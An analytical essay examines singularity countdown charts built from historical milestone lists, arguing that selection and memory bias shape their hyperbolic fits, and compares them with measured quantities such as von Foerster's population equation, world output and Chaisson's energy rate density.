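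Kelly accepts that history has accelerated, which Schmidhuber's memory rule does not require, and he thinks the acceleration is exponential. The steep part of an exponential curve, like Kurzweil's knee, depends on where the drawing stops. If the curve is extended by ten years and redrawn to fit the page, the part that looked vertical becomes almost flat and a new vertical part appears.

This is true of exponential curves, but Kelly misapplies it to the countdown chart. He says that exponential growth gives a perfectly straight line on a log-log plot. Exponential growth is straight only on a semi-log plot, and the straight line on the countdown chart represents a hyperbola. The 2026 reposting still has the mistake.

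A hyperbola with a fixed end date looks different depending on when it is observed. If Korotayev's curve for Modis's list described the world, an observer in 1800 would have seen about one milestone every 110 years and could have worked out that the end was 229 years away. Franklin would have put the end in 1800 only if the milestones on his own list had clustered near his own time. Kelly's conclusion about milestones therefore holds only if something like Schmidhuber's rule is true.

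Kelly also claims, too broadly, that any log-log graph of a function shows a singularity at the present. If major events had come exactly once a century, every gap would be 100 years and the countdown chart would show a horizontal line. The line slopes down towards the present only if the compiler lists events at every scale, from billions of years ago to a few years ago.

Kurzweil replied that growth can be smooth and still have sudden consequences. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, which looks identical on a logarithmic axis but changed society. This is a good answer for computing, where the level of the curve matters and has been measured, but it doesn't help with the milestones, which have no level. Kurzweil also repeated what he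 had told Drum, that his countdown charts show only past acceleration, but the memory objection is about whether that acceleration is real.

### An evenly spread list gives a hyperbola

If Schmidhuber's rule holds, a list will contain about as many events from 10 to 100 years ago as from 100 to 1,000 years ago, and about the same number in each earlier tenfold step. The table shows the number of entries in each step for three lists. The third is Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, with the dates Modis assigned to it.

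| Years before 2000 | Canonical milestones | Panov | Sagan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion or more | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
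| 10 to 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Less than 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

From 100 years ago to several billion, the canonical list and Panov's each have about the same number of milestones in every tenfold step back in time, even though each step covers ten times as much time as the one before it. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, describes the same regularity as a law of evolution: each time the distance to the present falls by a factor of ten, the rate of development rises by a factor of ten.

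The following calculation does not come from any of these writers, but readers can check it against Modis's dates. Suppose the first event on a list happened T years ago and each later event is r times closer to the present than the one before. The dates are then T, T/r, T/r² and so on. The gap after an event T years ago is T − T/r, or T(1 − 1/r). The rate of events is one divided by the gap, or k/T, where k = 1/(1 − 1/r). In the halving series, r and k are both 2.

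The formula k/T is a hyperbola whose end date is the compiler's present. It follows from the even spread, with no assumption about what drives evolution. Its exponent is exactly 1 for any r, so the matching exponents of the two lists show only that both compilers spread their events evenly in logarithmic time. The agreement is still informative, because other habits of memory would give a different exponent. For example, the exponent would be 2 if each doubling of distance into the past received half as many events as the one before it.

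The canonical list has 27 milestones, dated from 10 billion years ago to 5 years ago. If each milestone is r times as old as the next, then r²⁶ = 2 billion and r = 2.28. The gap after each milestone is then its age divided by k, where k = r/(r − 1) = 1.78. This predicts a gap of about 6,170 years after agriculture, and the gap in Modis's list is 6,093 years.

Korotayev's fitted constant for the same list is 2.054 rather than 1.78. Modis's milestones are not perfectly even, which raises the constant to 1.90. Counting the time left until 2029 instead of 2000 raises it further to 1.97. The rest of the difference comes from Korotayev's exponent, which is 1.003 rather than 1.

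The constant therefore depends mainly on how many events the compiler chose to list, so it is a mistake to read the number 2 as a property of evolution. Over the same span, 14 evenly spread milestones would give 1.24 and 50 would give 2.82. Panov's list has 20 entries over a slightly shorter span, and evenly spread entries would give 1.54. Korotayev's constant for Panov's list is 1.886, which is also lower than the constant for Modis's list.

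The end date is harder to explain by memory. An evenly spread list should converge on the compiler's present, around 2000, but Korotayev's best fit is 29 years later. Almost all of the difference comes from the last gap, after the 1950 group of milestones. An even spread predicts a gap of 28 years, but the gap in Modis's list is 45 years. With the exponent held at 1, the best-fitting end date is about 2027 for the whole list and about 2003, give or take two decades, without the last gap.

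### What a high R² can and cannot show

Korotayev's R² values of about 0.999 are weaker evidence than they look, because the gaps span so many powers of ten that ordinary scatter barely lowers R². His curve for Modis's list typically misses a gap by about 20 per cent. A curve that typically missed by a factor of 1.8 would still have an R² of 0.99, and one that missed by a factor of 3.6 would have 0.95.

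R² is also a poor guide to the end date. Moving the end of the hyperbola from 2029 to 2000 lowers R² only from 0.9989 to 0.9986, even though the scatter around the curve is about a fifth larger.

On a logarithmic time axis covering the same span as Modis's milestones, the gaps between 27 random dates would typically follow a hyperbola with an R² of about 0.97. Modis's milestones are more regular than that, partly because of how he made the list. He collected 302 dates from thirteen lists and sorted them into time buckets that grew longer towards the past. He chose the buckets so that each held one cluster of dates, and took the peak of each cluster as a canonical milestone. This favours one milestone per bucket, and so an even spread on the logarithmic axis.

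A high R² rules out curves of the wrong shape. Korotayev's best exponential fit to the same data has an R² of only 0.28. But R² cannot show whether a hyperbola comes from the events or from the way people choose them, because the curve has the same shape either way.

### Different compilers with the same present

Modis first used 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, and critics objected that the selection could be biased. He thought of bias as depending on each author's knowledge and specialty, so he then looked for independent lists. Combining many lists is a good way to remove such individual biases, but it cannot remove a bias that all the authors share, such as one that comes from living at about the same time.

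The same applies to Korotayev's comparison. Modis and Panov shared no sources, but they finished their lists within about a year of each other, so they looked back from almost the same moment. Under the memory rule, such compilers should agree on the shape and approximate end of the curve even without shared sources.

Sagan's calendar is evidence that the format of a list can change how fast history appears to move. His entries for the last 5,000 years come roughly one per second of his cosmic year, at dates such as 4,800, 4,300, 3,800 and 3,400 years ago, so his list shows history moving at a steady pace since the first dynasties of Egypt. Modis noticed this and thought the calendar's time buckets drove the choice of events. His criticism is fair, and it applies equally to a list built from logarithmic buckets.

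Two facts count against the strict memory rule. Sagan's list has 13 entries between 100 million and a billion years ago but only 2 between a million and ten million, so not every compiler follows the rule. If people gave equal space to each doubling, the most recent decades would also be crowded with milestones, but the last century has too few, which is partly why Modis added a list of his own.

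Compilers may hesitate to judge recent events. In that case, the memory rule would hold only up to about a century ago, and the most recent gaps, which determine the end date, would depend on the few events that Modis and Panov were willing to add.

### Whether recent events are really denser

Defenders of the charts can reply that the lists get denser towards the present because events did become more frequent. The memory rule describes how a list might look even if the pace of events had been steady, but it doesn't show that the pace was steady. Schmidhuber notes in his entry for the mid-twentieth century that the population grew from 1.6 billion to 6 billion in that century. More people can make more discoveries, fight larger wars and build on more earlier inventions, so it would be surprising if a typical Stone Age century had contained as much change as the twentieth.

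The reply is even stronger for the distant past. Palaeontologists know about the first complex cells from rocks that anyone can examine again, not from memory. Forgetfulness could explain the long gap between the origin of life and those cells only if the period contained many changes as important as the Cambrian explosion and researchers had overlooked them.

But old records are also coarser even when no human memory is involved. Modis's milestone at 430 million years ago combines the Cambrian explosion with the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* list he used dates the plants to 420 million years ago and the reptiles to 340 million, so the entry joins events 80 million years apart. He counts three separate milestones in the last hundred years, but the car, the transistor and the internet would look like a single event from 430 million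 years away.

A modern list of milestones can mix real acceleration with selective memory. Quantities measured the same way throughout, such as population, largely avoid this problem because nobody has to decide which years are worth remembering.

### A test with older lists

Lists compiled in different centuries could show whether the acceleration comes from memory or from history itself. On the canonical list, four of the eight milestones of the last 5,000 years fall in the last 250. If memory creates this pattern, a scholar writing in 1800 would also have put about half of the milestones of the previous 5,000 years after 1550. If Korotayev's hyperbola, which ends in 2029, describes the world, only about a quarter would fall there. The fitted end date provides a second check. If memory creates the pattern, a list made in 1800 should give an end date in the early nineteenth century, whereas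 a real process should give roughly the same date for every list.

A single old list would prove little, since the difference is between two and four entries out of eight. Researchers would need dozens of lists from several centuries, chosen without looking at the gaps first. Scholars in 1800 also had different ideas about which events were important and knew very little about the age of the Earth, so the comparison would have to keep to recorded history. Successive editions of one encyclopaedia might work best, because the kind of list would change less as the date of writing advanced.

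Cutting a modern list short is easier but less useful. If Modis's canonical list stops at 1900, the best-fitting hyperbola with an exponent of 1 ends around 2030. If it stops at the Industrial Revolution, the best fit ends around 2080, with an uncertainty of more than a century. Neither date is close to the cut, but this is weak evidence against Kelly's claim about Franklin, because Modis chose the earlier milestones from the viewpoint of 2000 and left out whatever people in 1800 considered important and later generations forgot. A list that is evenly spread as seen from 2000 gives a date in the twenty-first century wherever it is cut.

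Modis's second list is the closest thing to a test so far. He compiled it about 25 years after the first, and the fitted peak moved forward too. The memory explanation predicts this shift, but a logistic fit that tends to put its peak just before the last entry would also produce it. Twenty-five years is also a short interval, and Modis compiled both lists.

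## How the milestones were chosen, dated and weighted

Kurzweil's chart of canonical milestones, his chart of fifteen lists and one of Korotayev's two fits all depend on raw data that Modis printed in an appendix to his 2002 paper. Modis first searched the internet for phrases such as "Major Events in the History of" and found scores of timelines, many of them classroom assignments. He kept those that seemed complete and credible, and also used books, a symposium and a private correspondent.

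| List | Purpose | Dated events | Period covered (years ago) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar | Popular science | 47 | 15 billion to 0 |
| American Museum of Natural History | Museum timeline | 20 | 13 billion to 508 |
| *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | History of life | 16 | 3.5 billion to 0 |
| University of Arizona website | Teaching | 17 | 4 billion to 0 |
| Paul Boyer | Reply to Modis's question | 23 | 15 billion to 100 |
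| John Barrow and Joseph Silk | *Scientific American* article on the early universe | 23 | 20 billion to 100,000 |
| Jean Heidmann, *Cosmic Odyssey* | Book on the cosmos | 12 | 15 billion to 400 |
| Symposium at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), 1991 | History of life | 18 | 4.6 billion to 2 million |
| Phillip Tobias | Chapter on human origins | 23 | 16 million to 5,000 |
| David Nelson, University of Memphis | Timeline of life | 22 | 4.5 billion to 59,000 |
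| Göran Burenhult, *The First Humans* | Book on human origins | 23 | 60 million to 35,000 |
| Donald Johanson and Blake Edgar, *From Lucy to Language* | Book on human origins | 14 | 4.4 million to 100,000 |
| Modis himself | The 2002 paper | 25 | 15 billion to 5 |

Modis gives the total as 302 dates, but these lists add up to 283, and he does not explain the difference.

Only Boyer and Modis set out to name the 25 most significant milestones in the history of the universe. Modis argues that the other compilers did the same by choosing what to include. That is fair for the museum's timeline, but the list from Johanson and Edgar's book catalogues humans and their extinct relatives, from *Ardipithecus ramidus* to *Homo sapiens*, and nobody claimed that each new species was a turning point in cosmic history.

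The thirteen lists are also not fully independent. Tobias's chapter comes from the published proceedings of the UCLA symposium, which Modis counts as another list. Boyer's entries "First humans" (2.6 million years ago) and "Widespread use of stone tools" (1.7 million) match Sagan's in wording and date. In 2006 Modis admitted that he had not succeeded very well in finding independent sources. Boyer had sent his milestones without dates, so Modis added them himself. Modis's own list consisted of guesses, and he called both lists "heavily biased" by the other twelve.

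Modis also supplied the exact years for Sagan's calendar and the museum's timeline. Counting Boyer's list and his own, he supplied 115 of the 283 dates, or about four in ten. For Sagan's calendar, he presumably did little more than convert days and seconds into years. Some dates in other lists are probably mistakes. The museum's list has anatomically modern humans appearing only 15,000 years ago, compared with 110,000 in Tobias's. Heidmann's list dates the invention of writing to 40,000 years ago, compared with 5,000 on three other lists.

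### From 283 dates to 28 milestones

Modis tried dividing time into equal buckets of several different sizes before settling on buckets of increasing length, each containing one cluster of dates. He describes each canonical date as the peak of its cluster, but his published dates match the simple averages of the entries.

| Canonical milestone | Modis's date | Entries | Range of their dates | Average |
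|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian explosion | 430 million | 37 | 290 to 600 million | 430 million |
| First mammals and dinosaurs | 210 million | 12 | 180 to 250 million | 210 million |
| Asteroid collision | 54.6 million | 13 | 38 to 66 million | 54.6 million |
| First hominids | 28.5 million | 2 | 27 and 30 million | 28.5 million |
| *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 | 5 | 500,000 to 630,000 | 556,000 |

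The averaged dates often differ from the dates of the events they represent. Five lists include the extinction that killed the dinosaurs. Four of them date it to 65 or 66 million years ago, while Sagan's calendar puts it in the same entry as the first flowers, 120 million years ago. The canonical date is more than ten million years later than those four dates because the cluster also contains nine entries on other subjects, including five groups of fossil primates from Burenhult's book. Modis also merged the Cambrian explosion with later plants and animals, which moved its date about 100 million years towards the present.

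The milestone for the first hominids has hardly any support. Its date is the average of those given for "small mammals, humanoids" on a teaching website and for two kinds of early primate in Burenhult. Modis's own list puts the first hominids at 6 million years ago. Kurzweil's version of the chart labels the milestone "first hominoids", the wider group that includes all apes, which suits the date better.

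The method groups entries by date alone, so it can split one event between several clusters. Five lists include the mastery of fire, at dates from 230,000 to 1.3 million years ago. The canonical date for domesticating fire is 325,000 years ago, but Modis's own date for it, 500,000, went into the average for *Homo sapiens*. The milestone at 1,440 years ago, which covers the fall of Rome and the invention of zero, depends on Sagan's calendar alone, because every date between 1,000 and 1,900 years ago comes from that list.

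### Rescaling the lists

Before comparing the lists, Modis had to account for their different levels of detail. If a compiler lists one event in a period of 300 years, Modis's measure of complexity (one divided by the gap between events) gives 1/300, or about 0.003. If another compiler divides the same period into three equal parts, each event counts for 1/100, and the total is 0.03. Tripling the number of events therefore multiplies the total complexity for the same period by nine.

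Modis reasoned that a compiler who lists more events must be including less important ones, so he scaled the lists to give those covering the same period the same total complexity. He then plotted them together, found "good agreement", and wrote that the thirteen sources corroborated one another. Part of that agreement comes from the rescaling. Only the similar rise within each list is evidence that the sources agree, and most of the lists cover only part of the period.

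### Kurzweil's fifteen lists

Kurzweil offers his chart of fifteen lists as proof that the straight line "does not depend on my particular selection of events", and treats the scatter around the line as statistical noise.

The fifteen lists are Modis's thirteen, Richard Coren's list of transitions, and one that Modis published in 2003. Modis complained that this last list was the average of the original thirteen, and that Kurzweil had therefore counted the same data twice while claiming fifteen independent sources. The last two dates in Coren's list count back from 2140, so digital computing appears as 195 years ago, although Coren meant 1945.

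Several of the lists show no acceleration when plotted alone. The UCLA list has one entry every 100 million years, starting 600 million years ago: invertebrates, fish, life on land, coal swamps, dinosaurs and birds, flowering plants. In Johanson and Edgar's list, the first six gaps average about 333,000 years and the last six about 367,000.

A chart that combines such lists slopes downwards anyway. The UCLA gaps are nearly 300 times as long as Johanson and Edgar's, and they lie much further back in time. On a log-log chart, the two lists form level stretches at different heights, which together look like a falling line. The slope therefore partly reflects how closely each group of specialists examines its period. Of the 50 dates between one and ten million years ago, 32 come from the three works on human origins. A book on horse evolution might have filled the same period just as densely.

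The broader lists support Kurzweil better. The gaps between events in the museum's timeline shrink, although unevenly, from billions of years to a few thousand, and a specialist's choice of period does not explain that. The broader lists show that Kurzweil's selection of milestones did not create the slope, but the fifteen lists together are much weaker evidence than fifteen independent confirmations would be.

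### The cow's countdown

Kevin Drum complained in the Washington Monthly about where Kurzweil's chart stopped, while other critics objected to the events on it. World of Weird Things' *ray kurzweil's exponential mythology* (2009) described the exponential curve as a talking point that lets enthusiasts dismiss any critic by accusing them of thinking in straight lines.

Kurzweil's chart includes mammals, primates and humans as milestones. The biologist P. Z. Myers objected that biologists could find similar divisions in the ancestry of cows, which kept pace with primates for the first few billion years of the chart. He asked, "Were they on course to the Singularity? Are they still?" The blog post *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011) quotes his objection with approval.

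Kurzweil's first five entries, from the origin of life to the mammals, are part of the ancestry of cows as well as humans. The next entries follow the biological classification of humans from the class Mammalia to the order Primates, the superfamily Hominoidea, the family Hominidae, the genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens* and *Homo sapiens sapiens*, with entries for upright walking and spoken language in between. A group cannot be older than the larger group that contains it, so the dates must move towards the present.

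The milestones leading to cows form a similar series. On rough textbook dates, mammals appeared 200 million years ago, even-toed hoofed animals 55 million, the cattle family 20 million and the genus *Bos* about 2 million. The gaps shrink from 145 to 35 to 18 million years. Working outwards from a living species through its relatives usually produces a countdown like this.

Kurzweil could reply that he follows the human line because it led to technology, and that his theory is about stages that build on one another. That is a reasonable way to tell the story, but it makes the chart a poor test of the theory, because any list that keeps only the steps toward a known ending will appear to lead there. Modis similarly concedes that his analysis ignores how complexity evolved elsewhere in the universe, and adds that "the human point of view is all that counts".

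The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, extends the objection to any account in which cosmic history moves towards a goal. Drawing on Nietzsche, he argues that such accounts always reflect the culture and time of the person who gives them, and that nobody can confirm or refute them without standing outside history. This may be true of Kurzweil's claims about destiny, but it is too sweeping for his chart, because researchers could check whether gaps also shrink on lists of events from other lineages.

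Myers's objection does not apply to the last part of the chart. Writing and the steam engine are human inventions, so a similar countdown for cows would stall about 10,000 years ago, when people domesticated them. But the biological entries make up more than half the length of Kurzweil's line, and he relies on them to show that the acceleration is older than technology.

### Are the milestones equally important?

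Modis's complexity measure assumes that all the canonical milestones are equally important. Kurzweil's and Korotayev's charts rely on the weaker assumption that compilers applied the same standard of importance to every period. If compilers accepted less important events in recent times, that alone would shrink the gaps between milestones.

Modis supports the assumption with the Pareto rule, under which 20 per cent of items often account for 80 per cent of the total. He infers that the top milestones carry most of the importance and differ little among themselves. But in a distribution that follows the rule, the top group is as unequal as the whole, so a fifth of the top milestones would again carry four-fifths of the group's importance. Among 28 canonical milestones, the leading six would be about fifteen times as important, on average, as the other 22.

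Boyer's and Modis's own lists can be compared directly because both men were answering the same question. Boyer, a biochemist, placed 14 of his 23 past milestones more than two billion years ago, including photosynthesis and the use of oxygen to make ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Modis placed 4 of his 25 that early. Boyer listed nothing between the first plants with stems and roots, 400 million years ago, and the first humans, 2.6 million years ago, so if the canonical milestones are all equally important, he missed six in that period.

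The gaps between milestones in Boyer's list also do not shrink steadily. They average about 260 million years from 3.9 to 2.1 billion years ago, and the next gap is 1.4 billion years. Modis supplied the dates, but no plausible change to them would make that gap shorter than the ones before it.

The assumption that all milestones are equally important matters most for the entry at 50 years ago, which combines DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik. Modis states that when several events share a date, the milestone's importance is the sum of theirs, so by his rule this entry should count for more than an ordinary milestone. If it were about 57 per cent more important than the average, its complexity would fall exactly on his exponential curve instead of close to the logistic one. Modis warned that his confidence levels leave out errors from the equal-importance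 assumption.

### Splitting Sputnik from the transistor

The bundled entries also affect the date of the singularity, which is where the best-fitting hyperbola (with an exponent of 1) ends. Small editorial changes that another compiler might reasonably have made can move that date by decades.

| Change to the canonical list | End of the best-fitting hyperbola |
|---|---|
| None | 2027 |
| The wheel (about 3500 BC) and writing (about 3200 BC) become two milestones | 2036 |
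| The transistor (1947) and Sputnik (1957) become two milestones | 1995 |
| The 1950 group joins modern physics (1900) as one milestone | 2070 |

When Sputnik has its own entry, the gap after the transistor is only ten years, whereas the original curve predicts about forty. To fit so short a gap, the hyperbola has to end much earlier, in the year of Modis's last milestone. Merging the 1950 group with modern physics moves the end later, because it leaves a single gap of 95 years after 1900.

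Separating writing from the wheel adds a gap of only 300 years. That raises the curve's pace across all of history, so the end date has to move later to fit the 45 years between 1950 and the Internet. This change is smaller, at nine years, but it comes from an editorial choice about events 5,000 years ago.

None of these choices is clearly wrong. Transistors and nuclear energy both came out of modern physics, and Sputnik opened the space age, which many people would count as a separate milestone. The quality of the fit doesn't show which choice is best either, since the version that ends in 1995 still has an R² of about 0.998.

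### How much dating errors matter

Kurzweil argues that such details are noise on a line that spans about ten powers of ten. This is reasonable for dates, since an error by a factor of two moves a point by less than a third of one tenfold step. If every gap on the canonical list were wrong by about a factor of two, in random directions, the slope of the line would still usually be within 5 per cent of 1. The misplaced asteroid and the uncertain date for fire therefore have almost no effect on the slope.

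Kurzweil was also careful with his own dates. In *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, the source notes for the chart, he supports his date for the origin of life with research papers on carbon particles in Greenland rocks and traces of life in ancient lava. Such papers can establish when life began, but not which events belong on the list. For example, Kurzweil includes the first mammals but omits the first flowering plants, which Modis includes.

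Combining many lists of milestones cancels out random errors, but not preferences that the compilers share. If most compilers choose events on the lineage leading to humans, or include more events from periods they know well, adding lists only makes the same slope look more certain. The end date depends on a few recent gaps between milestones, so even random errors there have little chance to cancel.

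The gaps between the most recent milestones have the weakest sources. Modis says only one of the twelve outside lists, Sagan's, covers the twentieth century, with a single catch-all entry dated to the present. The dates of 50 and 5 years ago come from Modis alone.

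## Whether measured quantities accelerate in the same way

Modis had to choose milestones, but counting people or measuring the price of a calculation requires no such choice. If history as a whole speeds up along a hyperbola, at least some quantities with real units should too. World population comes closest, and an end date for its curve was published four decades before Modis and Panov drew up their lists.

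### Von Foerster's equation

On 4 November 1960, *Science* published a paper by the Austrian-American physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Its title dated doomsday to Friday 13 November 2026.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they compete for food, and a growth rate that falls as numbers rise gives a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his students argued that people, unlike flies, can communicate, which lets them act together against hunger, disease and other dangers. A larger population might then grow faster per person. The group set the growth rate per person equal to a₀N^(1/k), where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants. If k is 1, the yearly increase is proportional to N², the rule behind Korotayev's hyperbola.

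The solution is N = K/(t* − t)^k. The three authors fitted it to 24 estimates of world population, the oldest for the time of Christ, and obtained k = 0.990 ± 0.009, K = 179 billion and t* = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. The fraction 0.87 of a year falls on 13 November, the date of von Foerster's 115th birthday, as Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* points out. The exact day was a joke, since the error was five and a half years either way.

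On this curve the population always doubles in about half the time that remains. The doubling time is about 33 years in 1960, five years in 2016 and a few months at the end of 2025. On 12 November 2026 the equation gives about 62 trillion people, or one for every two square metres of land. This crowding explains the paper's best-known line, that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death".

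"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also calculates how closely earlier rulers could have forecast the date from population figures up to their own time. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of it, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. Estimates from a real hyperbola should close in on one date like this as the data lengthen, whereas the date in Kelly's mirage moves with the observer. This is not quite the test the milestone lists need, because nobody in Charlemagne's time had a figure for world population and the early numbers are modern reconstructions.

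The equation gives absurd results when extended far enough into the past. Its figure of 200,000 people a million years ago is conceivable, but it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe.

### The population when the date passed

The table compares the equation with United Nations estimates for the middle of each year.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
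|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

For thirty years, the world had more people than the doomsday equation predicted. Umpleby reported in *Science* in 1987 that population was still above the prediction, and IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) notes that the equation was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s. Population fell below the prediction around 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and its doomsday date. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds population still above the prediction at that point, while the historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true*, says it fell behind from about 1993. Both can be right,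 since actual and predicted population then differed by only about 1 per cent.

Growth had left the hyperbola about twenty years earlier. The equation's growth rate is roughly one divided by the years remaining, so it climbs from 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 2.7 per cent in 1990. Actual growth peaked above 2 per cent in the early 1960s and fell below the equation's rate in the mid-1970s. The population stayed above the curve for two more decades only because earlier growth had put it well above. So Korotayev can date the departure to the early 1970s, while Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, can call the formula right until the 1990s.

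About 8.3 billion people were alive when the date arrived, according to United Nations figures in Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), which also gives a forecast peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026) cites US Census Bureau figures of 8.2 billion in July 2026 and a forecast peak of 10.6 billion in 2092. Even the current population is uncertain by around a hundred million.

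TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. His paper called for a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism that would hold the population at a chosen level, and estimated that this would require halving the birth rate and having slightly more than two children per family. The birth rate is now a little under half its 1960 level, and women have about 2.2 children on average. This decline mostly happened without such a mechanism, although some governments pushed hard for smaller families.

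The economist Javier Birchenall, writing in *Science* in 2026, argues that von Foerster's mistake was to turn a passing stage of demographic history into a timeless law. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replies that the paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected some limit to intervene. Rocha is probably right about von Foerster, but Birchenall's warning still applies to anyone who treats a hyperbola fitted to old data as a law of nature. The curve failed because people chose smaller families, a change that is not in the equation and was not visible in the data up to 1960. The growth rate peaked soon after the paper was published.

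### Nielsen's straight line

The physicist Ron Nielsen identifies hyperbolic growth by plotting reciprocals. If N = 1/(a − kt), then 1/N = a − kt, a straight line that falls to zero at the end date. (His a and k are not von Foerster's constants.) The reciprocal of an exponential curve is not a straight line. In *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017), Nielsen uses this method to argue against economists who divide history into a long stagnation and a sudden explosion. Because a straight line has no corner, he sees no moment at which one regime gave way to another.

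He concludes that population and output both grew hyperbolically until around 1950, when they began to shift to slower paths still close to the old ones. For population, he gives a = 8.724 and k = 0.004267, with N in billions. These constants put the end of the curve in about 2044, 17 years later than von Foerster's date, which came from much the same kind of data.

His starting date for the slowdown is hard to reconcile with these constants. They give 5.3 billion people for the year 2000, when there were 6.2 billion. The actual population stayed above his hyperbola for the first six decades of the slowdown he describes, until about 2012. The hyperbola does eventually fail, giving a far too high 13 billion people for the middle of 2026.

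### World output

If more people produce more ideas, and ideas raise output per head, total output should rise faster than population. In the simplest version, output per person above subsistence is proportional to the population, N. Total surplus output is then proportional to N², so if N follows C/(t* − t), surplus output is proportional to 1/(t* − t)². In *Introduction to Social Macrodynamics*, Korotayev, Malkov and Khaltourina (2006) found that a squared hyperbola of this kind fitted world output from the year 1 to 1973 very closely. The curve's singularity fell in 2005, and they remarked that an economist with these data could have announced an economic doomsday for that year.

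The squared curve grows at a rate of two divided by the years remaining. That is about 6 per cent in 1973, not far above actual growth during the boom of those decades, but 20 per cent in 1995, when the world economy was growing by around 3 per cent. Nielsen's constants for output, fitted without the square, give an end date of about 1979. He nevertheless described output in 2017 as still close to its historical trajectory, 38 years after his formula had gone to infinity. Choosing between two reasonable formulas for the same quantity thus moves the singularity by about 26 years, and no singularity occurred at either date.

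The evidence for a hyperbola before about 1800 is thin. Angus Maddison's historical estimates, which Nielsen uses, give about 226 million people in the year 1 and 267 million in the year 1000, an increase of 18 per cent. Over the same period, the population roughly doubles in both von Foerster's equation, from 95 to 187 million, and Nielsen's line, from 115 to 224 million. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev told Tiroler Tageszeitung that the fit is good only from 1600 to the middle of the twentieth century, a period of about 350 years.

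For most of the world before 1500, Maddison had no production records, so he calculated output by multiplying the estimated population by an assumed income close to subsistence. A hyperbola in his early output figures is therefore largely the population curve, and adds little further evidence of acceleration.

Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tested the claim that the growth rate has risen in proportion to the size of the economy since the beginning of farming. He concluded that the evidence is weak, because early population figures are too unreliable to show a steady rise in the growth rate. The record fits about equally well with millennia of slow growth followed by one large jump around the Industrial Revolution. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, dates the start of such a growth spiral to about 1700. Naudé does not test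 the hyperbola, but giving a start date conflicts with Nielsen's claim that the curve cannot have one.

A single jump is one milestone on the countdown charts and does not establish a law of acceleration. Korotayev could correctly answer that uncertain data cannot refute the hyperbola either. But that leaves his claim about billions of years supported by a close fit over a few centuries and by the milestones themselves.

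Scott Alexander's blog post *1960* (2019) attributes both failures to a break in the same feedback loop. More people had more ideas, which produced more food and goods, which supported more people. The post dates the end of the singularity to 1960, because population growth then stopped keeping up with wealth. The Industrial Revolution's machines had partly made up for the shortage of people, but the economy became slower at turning its gains into new researchers. Alexander suggests that artificial intelligence might restore the loop by letting people turn money directly into research.

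### Power per kilogram, from galaxies to computers

Population and output exist only for the human end of a countdown chart. In *Cosmic Evolution* (2001) and later papers, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson proposed energy rate density, the power that flows through a system divided by its mass, which can in principle be calculated for a star, a plant or a city. All three need a flow of energy to keep their structure, and he uses energy rate density as a measure of their complexity. His approximate values, here in watts per kilogram, are higher for systems that appeared later.

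| System | Watts per kilogram | Multiple of the previous value |
|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00005 | – |
| Sun | 0.0002 | 4 |
| Earth | 0.0075 | 38 |
| Plants | 0.09 | 12 |
| Human body | 2 | 22 |
| Human brain | 15 | 8 |
| Modern society | 50 | 3 |

The measure has clear advantages over Modis's because it has a unit and physicists who know nothing about the singularity could check each entry. The human body, for example, uses roughly 130 watts and weighs about 65 kilograms. The measure rises by a factor of a million in total, and most of the later steps took much less time than the early ones.

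It is hard to decide which mass to divide the energy by. For the Earth, Chaisson divides absorbed sunlight by the mass of the atmosphere and the upper ocean. Dividing by the mass of the whole planet gives about 0.00000002 watts per kilogram, far below the value for the galaxy. For society, he divides the world's energy use by the mass of human bodies and leaves out the buildings, roads and machines that consume most of that energy. *Global Human-Made Mass Exceeds All Living Biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri, Grozovski and colleagues, 2020) estimates the mass of such objects at about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Including them lowers the value for modern society to less than 0.02 watts per kilogram, a fifth of the value for plants.

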